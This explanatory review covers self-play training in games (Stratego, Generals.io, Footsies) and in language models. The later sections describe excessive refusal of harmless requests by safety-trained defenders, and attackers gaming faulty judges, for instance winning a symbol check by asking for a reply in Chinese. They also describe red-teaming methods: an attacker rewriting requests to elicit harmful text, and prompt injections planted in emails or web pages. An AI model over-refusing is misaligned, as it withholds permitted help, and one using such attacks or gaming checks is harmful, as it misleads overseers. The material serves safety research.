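DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, moves the reference policy instead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned from scratch through self-play, without any search. Its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Change the game's rewards so that players pay a penalty for straying from a reference policy.
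2. Train in the changed game until the policy settles.
3. Make that policy the new reference.

Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* how the two methods differ. R-NaD puts its penalty in the reward while keeping the game zero-sum, and the solutions of the successive games converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. MMD puts its penalty in the policy update. With a fixed magnet, its guarantee covers only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, so some exploitability remains.

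In the game where rock wins 2 points, the first solution with α = 0.5 is again 34% rock, 44% paper and 22% scissors. Using that policy as the new reference gives a second solution of 28 / 52 / 20, with an exploitability of 0.07. The fifth solution is about 24 / 50 / 26, with an exploitability of 0.02, even though the penalty was never weakened.

R-NaD uses past versions of the agent as a reference for the agent's moves, not as opponents. AlphaStar's penalty for drifting from human play works similarly, but its reference is a network trained on human games.

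The theory is less complete for agents that learn from sampled games. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) contains the first proof that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularised equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The proof covers the best policy that appears during training, which may not be the last one. It applies to the paper's algorithm, not to PPO, the standard method that most of the agents below use.

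### Seven algorithms in five games

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO already has counterparts to all three terms of MMD. PPO makes successful actions more likely and limits the size of each update, and developers usually add an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictable play. With a uniform magnet, MMD's middle term is an entropy bonus plus a constant. But PPO had mostly been a weak baseline in earlier papers. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had tuned it badly, partly because games with hidden information need a larger entropy bonus than single-agent tasks.

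To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games in which players can face between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations. One was Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The others were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. For each of seven algorithms in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each (5,250 runs in total), then ran the best five settings again with ten new seeds each for the final comparison (1,750 runs).

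| Basis of the method | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | PPO, PPG and MMD | Lowest exploitability overall, with little difference between the three |
| Policy gradients with a moving reference | R-NaD | Close to the first group in some games, usually worse |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Close to the first group in some games, usually worse |
| Double oracle | PSRO | Mostly poor, but found an equilibrium in some runs of one game |
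| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Poor in every game |

The results were similar when the agents played one another. None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or regret minimisation outperformed ordinary policy gradients. Researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly do better, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*.

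Rudolph and colleagues stress that their results don't prove their hypothesis. Four of the five games are alike. They tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, though PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Their tuning may also have missed good settings. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, and early experiments suggested all the algorithms would have kept improving.

The step limit probably hurt PSRO most, because PSRO has to divide its steps among many rounds of training. The policy-gradient methods also started from an entropy setting that had worked well in the original MMD experiments. The results are strong evidence that a developer with a limited budget should try PPO with a large entropy bonus before NFSP or PSRO. They are weaker evidence about pools of past selves and no evidence about leagues, since the seven algorithms included neither prioritised fictitious self-play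 (PFSP) nor an AlphaStar-style league.

### Ataraxos in Stratego

Stratego is a much larger test. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival agent, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this ranking overstates DeepNash's strength. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted, but by then most players had left Gravon, and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

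The rival agent, Ataraxos, learns from games against its current self, or a very recent version when a game spans several updates. Its training objective combines PPO's limit on update size with two penalties like those in MMD. One keeps the new policy near the policy that played the games. The other pulls it towards a reference policy, called the magnet, that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece.

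Both the pull and the step size shrink during training. In iteration n, the strength of the pull on moves is 0.05 / n^0.3, so it falls to about 0.002 by the end of the roughly 42,000 iterations. The learning rate, which sets the step size, falls by a factor of 20. Sokota and colleagues compare the regularisation to a reserve of energy. The agent doesn't reach its full strength if the regularisation shrinks too slowly. If it shrinks too quickly, the agent improves fast at first, but its play becomes predictable, it stops learning and it is often easy to exploit.

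Ataraxos's main training run took a week on 16 H100 processors. Training cost less than $8,000, including a second network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Faster hardware and software can't explain the whole difference in cost, because Ataraxos played only about a thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash.

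During a match, Ataraxos searches before each move. It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out about 1,000 short continuations, and applies one more MMD update to its policy for that move. The search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but without the penalty for departing from the trained policy, search lowered it to 1,733. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to quirks of the agent's own network that other opponents don't share. A learner that responds too strongly to the latest version of itself runs the same risk.

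Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he could look for its weaknesses between games. He had a $100 bonus to play for in each game. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

The agent had a longer test in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per player instead of 40. Without search, it beat three leading players over 50 games each. Its narrowest win was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. Niemeijer then played 50 more games against a version with search and the same starting arrangements, and lost 31 to 14 with 5 draws. If he had found a reliable way to beat the agent's strategy, he should have done better the second time.

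Sokota and colleagues also played 22 checkpoints from the Stratego run against one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, so the agent showed little sign of cycling or forgetting, even though it never trained against a pool of its past versions. Their tests did not include an attacker trained against the frozen agent.

### Four GPUs and a public ladder

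Straka and colleagues used an even simpler method for Generals.io. They trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, and left out MMD's penalty for moving away from the previous policy because PPO's own limit on update size kept training stable. The opponent was always the current policy. Early in training, the agent rarely found the enemy base on a full-size map, so they made the task easier by starting with the two bases only a few cells apart and gradually increasing the distance.

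After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent spent two months on the public one-against-one ladder. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%), including 70% of those against players rated 100 or higher. In a longer record, it beat the player the community considers the best of all time by 189 games to 67. The agent used the same checkpoint throughout, so this player had 256 games to find a reliable counter. Neither AlphaStar nor ROA-Star played any one person that many times, although Straka and colleagues don't report whether the player was looking for exploits.

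The agent also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program that had trained with human games, extra rewards and a population of three models. Its only loss came from a connection failure. This shows that an agent can reach a much higher level without a population, but the two agents differ in too many ways to conclude that the population was unnecessary.

### Averaging the network's weights

The agent on the ladder was not the latest network from training. After each iteration, Straka and colleagues updated a running average of the network's parameters θ:

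average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × θ.

Training continued from θ, and only the averaged network played on the ladder. The last 1,000 iterations make up about 63% of such an average, and everything more than 5,000 iterations old makes up less than 1%.

In three large training runs, the researchers compared the averaged network with the latest one every 1,000 iterations, over 500 games each time. At first the averaged network was weaker, because it still contained a large share of the untrained parameters. From iteration 4,000 on, it was stronger at every checkpoint of every run, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. By iteration 39,000 its lead had shrunk to 32 points, or about 55% of games won.

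Straka and colleagues suggest two reasons. Averaging smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and it may also preserve skills against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. If the second reason is right, averaging could provide some of the benefit of a pool with almost no extra computation, but only for recent opponents, because a skill that disappeared 10,000 iterations ago has almost no weight left in the average.

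Their test can't separate the two reasons, because the average played only the latest version of itself. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues compared averaged and latest networks against a fixed opponent. The averaged networks did as well or better, and their results varied less between runs, which fits the smoothing explanation. Averaging parameters also differs from averaging policies, as fictitious play does, and lacks fictitious play's guarantee.

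In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) used a running average as the magnet during training. They argue that a uniform magnet wastes effort in games with many useless moves. In one of their test games, players had to walk to a square on a grid to choose rock, paper or scissors, and forfeited if they missed all three. While the uniform magnet was strong, it pulled the agent towards random walking and forfeits. Once it was weak enough for the agent to reach the squares reliably, it was too weak to keep the agent mixing its choices, and the agent settled on nearly always making the same one.

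A magnet that follows the agent's own average stops pulling towards forfeits once the agent has learned to avoid them. Maidment and colleagues also argue that, as the agent cycles through strategies, the average becomes a mixture of them. They measured exploitability exactly in nine small games, with 24 runs per method. EMAgnet was less exploitable than PPO with a uniform magnet in most games, and the averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one. These results are more direct evidence than the Elo gains in Generals.io that averaging can make an agent harder to exploit, but they cover only small games.

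### A pool wins the matches in a fighting game

The evidence for a pool is better in *Footsies*, a simple fighting game in which movement, blocking and attacks counter one another in cycles. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared four ways of training. Two used PPO against the agent's latest self, one with a fixed entropy bonus and the other with a shrinking one. The third was EMAgnet. In the fourth, PFSP, the agent played 80% of its games against its latest self and 20% against 16 saved checkpoints, favouring those that beat it most often.

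The comparison between PFSP and PPO with a shrinking bonus is unusually well controlled, because the two used the same network, settings and number of steps and differed only in their opponents. PFSP beat all three other methods in direct matches. The researchers then froze all the agents, five per method, and trained three attackers against each one.

PFSP was not significantly less exploitable than either version of PPO, though five agents per method may have been too few to detect a moderate difference. Agents from all four methods rarely beat their attackers. The only significant difference in exploitability was between PFSP and EMAgnet. EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO in direct matches but lost to attackers most often. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr had all worked on EMAgnet, so they had little reason to present it unfavourably. They tuned all the methods only lightly, however, and draw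 no firm conclusions about which is best.

So in this game, adding past versions of the agent to its opponent pool made it stronger against other trained agents but did not clearly make it more robust. The pool was far simpler than AlphaStar's league because it contained no exploiters.

None of the four methods fixed two other problems. As the agents improved, they became less willing to start a fight, and many of their matches against an opponent that stood still ended in a timeout. Waiting may be hard to exploit, but it makes the agents dull to play against. The agents also almost never learned a special attack that wins the round if it lands. It requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then pressing a direction, which a random player does about once in 100,000 attempts. PPO with a fixed bonus learned the move briefly in training and then dropped it.

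A larger entropy bonus could make an attack that is charged by holding a button even harder to learn, because the bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions during a sequence that allows no variation. A pool of past selves doesn't help either if none of them ever used the attack. When McDonald and colleagues added three actions that switch the charge on and off, so that agents no longer had to hold the button, agents used the attack much more often. The main difficulty was therefore finding the attack and carrying it out.

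### What strong results against people leave open

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent showed their strength mainly in games against people. Niemeijer's 120 games and the 256 games on the Generals.io ladder make an easy exploit unlikely, but they don't rule out one that only a trained attacker would find. KataGo was already far stronger than any human when a trained attacker learned to beat it.

Regularisation also helps with some weaknesses more than others. It directly reduces cycling, and it may reduce forgetting by keeping neglected moves in use. But when both copies of an agent misjudge a position, such as KataGo's endangered ring, regularisation has no obvious way to correct the mistake unless random variation happens to produce the long sequence of moves that exposes it. A pool of past selves has the same limitation. The exploiters in a league at least search for such sequences, so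 the case for dropping pools is stronger than the case for dropping leagues.

None of these studies used equal computation to train a full league and a well-tuned agent that plays only its latest self on the same large game. AlphaStar's ablations come closest. Removing past opponents lowered Elo only slightly but led to more forgetting. Agents were penalized throughout for drifting from human play, but DeepMind had not tuned that penalty to replace a pool of past opponents, and the short test included no exploiters.

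## Do the same problems arise when language models train by self-play?

Developers also use self-play to train large language models, networks that have already learned to write by training on huge amounts of text. In a game, the model reads a description of the position, usually reasons in writing and then names its move. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce text that led to wins. Some researchers hope that games will improve a model's general reasoning, and others train a defending model against an attacking one to make the defender safer, but few aim to produce a champion.

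### Board, card and negotiation games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, with one network playing both sides. For comparison, they trained against three fixed opponents: a random player and two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Against the fixed language models, the learner improved at first and then levelled off. Self-play brought larger gains on reasoning tests. It raised a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

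Liu and colleagues argue that the learner in the Gemini run was exploiting its opponent's habits. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, while the self-play model stayed at 51–52% against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. These win rates don't establish exploitation, because real improvement would also produce a rising win rate, and a rate near 50% is normal in self-play. The reasoning tests don't depend on the training opponent, so they are better evidence.

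Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *MARSHAL*, with expert programs as the fixed opponents. The table gives normalised scores, with a slash between the first and second player's scores. Hanabi has one score because it is a cooperative card game.

| Trained on | Training opponent | Same game | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Itself | 75 / 32 | 31 / 15 | 58 / 28 | 30 |
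| Tic-tac-toe | Fixed expert | 88 / 42 | 20 / 6 | 47 / 36 | 12 |
| Kuhn poker | Itself | 79 / 22 | 28 / 13 | 64 / 62 | 29 |
| Kuhn poker | Fixed expert | 76 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

The model that learned tic-tac-toe from an expert became better at tic-tac-toe but was mostly worse at other games. The tests also used expert programs, so familiarity may explain part of its advantage. The model that learned Kuhn poker from an expert scored zero in every other game, even the closely related Leduc poker. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, but scores of exactly zero could also mean that the model had stopped giving valid moves, which would be a more general failure.

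Part of self-play's advantage may come from even matches. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model play six games against a random player, a copy of itself and tree-search programs of six strengths. They then trained a separate model on the games against each opponent. Training on games against the copy gave the best result, raising the average win rate against four test opponents from 32% to 50%. Those games also had the most varied moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones. The copy didn't change during the games, so this result supports training against evenly matched opponents, but not necessarily against ones that keep adapting.

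Zhang and colleagues also tried past versions as opponents. After one round of self-play, the improved model played the original in the second round and the version from round one in the third. Performance rose at first but fell slightly in the third round. They attribute the drop to overfitting from repeated training. They did not compare this with a model that always played its latest version, so the effect of the past opponents is unknown.

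Other researchers have the language model write strategies instead of changing its parameters. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), the model reads a summary of its opponent's average past policy and writes a policy to beat it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* warns that if the opponent's strategies are given equilibrium weights, most of the weight often falls on the newest counter-strategy, so the model may write a program that beats little else. Always showing the model five opponents is one remedy.

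### When a fixed opponent worked better

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which a hidden team tries to avoid discovery by the majority. The model first learned to imitate winning players. It then trained in one of three setups: playing one seat beside frozen teammates, every seat on one team, or every seat on both teams. In the first two setups, a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team.

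Before reinforcement learning, the model won 56.7% of its games against Gemma. After 40 steps of self-play it won 68.6%, although it had never played Gemma in training. Single-seat training did equally well at that point. Near step 90, however, the self-play model began writing until it hit the length limit, and restarting did not help. Single-seat training continued to 180 steps and reached 81.1%, and none of its 12 runs collapsed.

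The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the strength of the fixed opponent may matter. The model trained by He and colleagues could already beat Gemma about half the time, whereas the learner in SPIRAL was still losing every game to Gemini at step 16. A learner can improve a lot against a fixed opponent near its own level before the match becomes one-sided.

Single-seat training still overfitted the model to its opponent. The table gives win rates over six games, three of which the model had not trained on. The model had also not trained against Qwen3.8-27B.

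| Side played by the trained model | Opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden team | Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden team | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

When playing for the majority, the model learned to coordinate votes, which helped against both opponents. It also learned about hiding, but that helped only against Gemma. The game's rules determined who won, so a faulty judge can't explain the difference.

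### One model as attacker and defender

In safety training, the attacker tries to make the defender produce harmful text or break its instructions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender replies. A separate model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other.

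A defender could avoid every harmful reply by refusing everything, so the attacker also earns a reward when the defender refuses a harmless request. The attacker earns another reward for preserving the original request's intent. Without that reward, the attacker could turn every harmless request into a harmful one, and the defender would get no practice at helping.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only one side. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, even though its starting requests varied. The self-play attacker never used any one tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they also compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Training for some versions also included ordinary answers. The first two columns of results show the share of attacks that succeeded in two test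 sets, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildGuardTest attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary answers | 12.2% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary answers | 8.0% | 37.2% | 38.1% |

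The defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did worse than the self-play defender on new ones. Both defenders lost conversational quality, so self-play did not cause the loss. Training on ordinary answers restored the quality but reversed some of the safety gain.

The reward for answering harmless requests did not always prevent excessive refusal. A Llama model trained by self-play without private reasoning answered 53% of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, down from 98% before training. With the full method, it answered 94%.

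### Why GPT-Red trains against many defenders

OpenAI used separate attackers and defenders on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to find prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in an email, web page or other material that a model reads during a task. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

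In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a model that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This is the study's most direct evidence for continually training opponents.

In preliminary runs with only one defender, attackers often relied on a narrow class of attacks. Like AlphaStar's main exploiters, an attacker facing one defender needs only one method that works. Narrow attackers are of little use for training later models, so the team switched to many defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender often failed against others, which shows that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

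OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The team trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out some datasets and all agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software. The share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every held-out test and reached 89% on one. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could test draft attacks on GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded.

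These figures are strong evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but they don't isolate the effect of self-play, because successive GPT models differ in many ways. The test attacker was also GPT-Red, which had supplied the training attacks and received no further training against GPT-5.6. In Go, attackers regained high win rates when researchers trained them further against the patched programs.

### When the judge is wrong

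A Go program can misjudge a position, but the rules still determine who won. Safety training usually has no equally exact way to score the result. If the judge makes a mistake, the attacker can earn rewards for attacks that did not work, and the defender can learn to give harmful replies that the judge accepts.

As the defender improves, false wins make up a larger share of the attacker's wins. Suppose the judge catches every harmful reply but also marks 3% of safe replies as harmful. If 20% of attacks really succeed, about 11% of the attacker's wins are false. Once the defender has cut real successes to 2%, about 60% of the wins are false. Training then rewards the attacker more often for the judge's mistakes than for the defender's.

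Automatic checks that don't rely on a learned judge have loopholes too. In one of Wallace and colleagues' tasks, the defender had to avoid certain symbols, but the check also counted Chinese characters as violations, so the attacker could win by asking for a reply in Chinese. The team also had to reject attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the defender to translate it.

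Self-RedTeam's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's score below zero. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender would switch to refusing if its response to any prompt scored lower. But the judge assigns the score, so the guarantee covers only harm the judge recognises. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the guarantee. Real training adds other rewards and may never reach an equilibrium.

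Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam's gains depended on its judge, WildGuard. They trained a second model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and this model did better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures, although WildGuard did some of the scoring. Results on tests with predefined labels also improved in most cases. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from WildGuard's quirks, but these results can't rule out mistakes that both judges share.

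### What a pretrained model can lose

Language models start self-play with broad knowledge, as AlphaStar's agents did after imitating human games. They therefore need less training to play sensibly, but bad training can damage abilities unrelated to the game.

SPIRAL includes an example. When one network plays both sides, one side may have a built-in advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and learns from

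A = R − b,

where R is the result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning in writing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The opponent was the current model in both cases, so the learning rule caused this failure, not the schedule.

### Cycling, forgetting and new attackers

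Narrow attackers, overfitting to one opponent and excessive refusal have all appeared in language models. There is less evidence of cycling. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports it in a related kind of training, where one model writes reasoning questions and another solves them. The question writer has to vary its questions within each batch but can return to old types in later batches. In GPT-Red's training, later attackers generally did better than earlier ones against both old and new defenders, which is evidence against cycling or serious forgetting by the attacker. This result doesn't show whether the defenders kept their resistance to old attacks.

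He et al. saw something close to forgetting. Between steps 180 and 240, their model's win rate on the training games rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, but its win rate on the other three games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%. In Resistance, one of those three, its wins as a spy dropped from 52 out of 60 to 27, and the training games did not test its skill in that role.

Researchers have done little to test whether a finished defender would hold up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The closest test of Self-RedTeam used X-Teaming, which adapts its attack over several turns of conversation. Self-play lowered X-Teaming's success rate against three Qwen models from 76–88% to 62–80%, so most attacks still worked.
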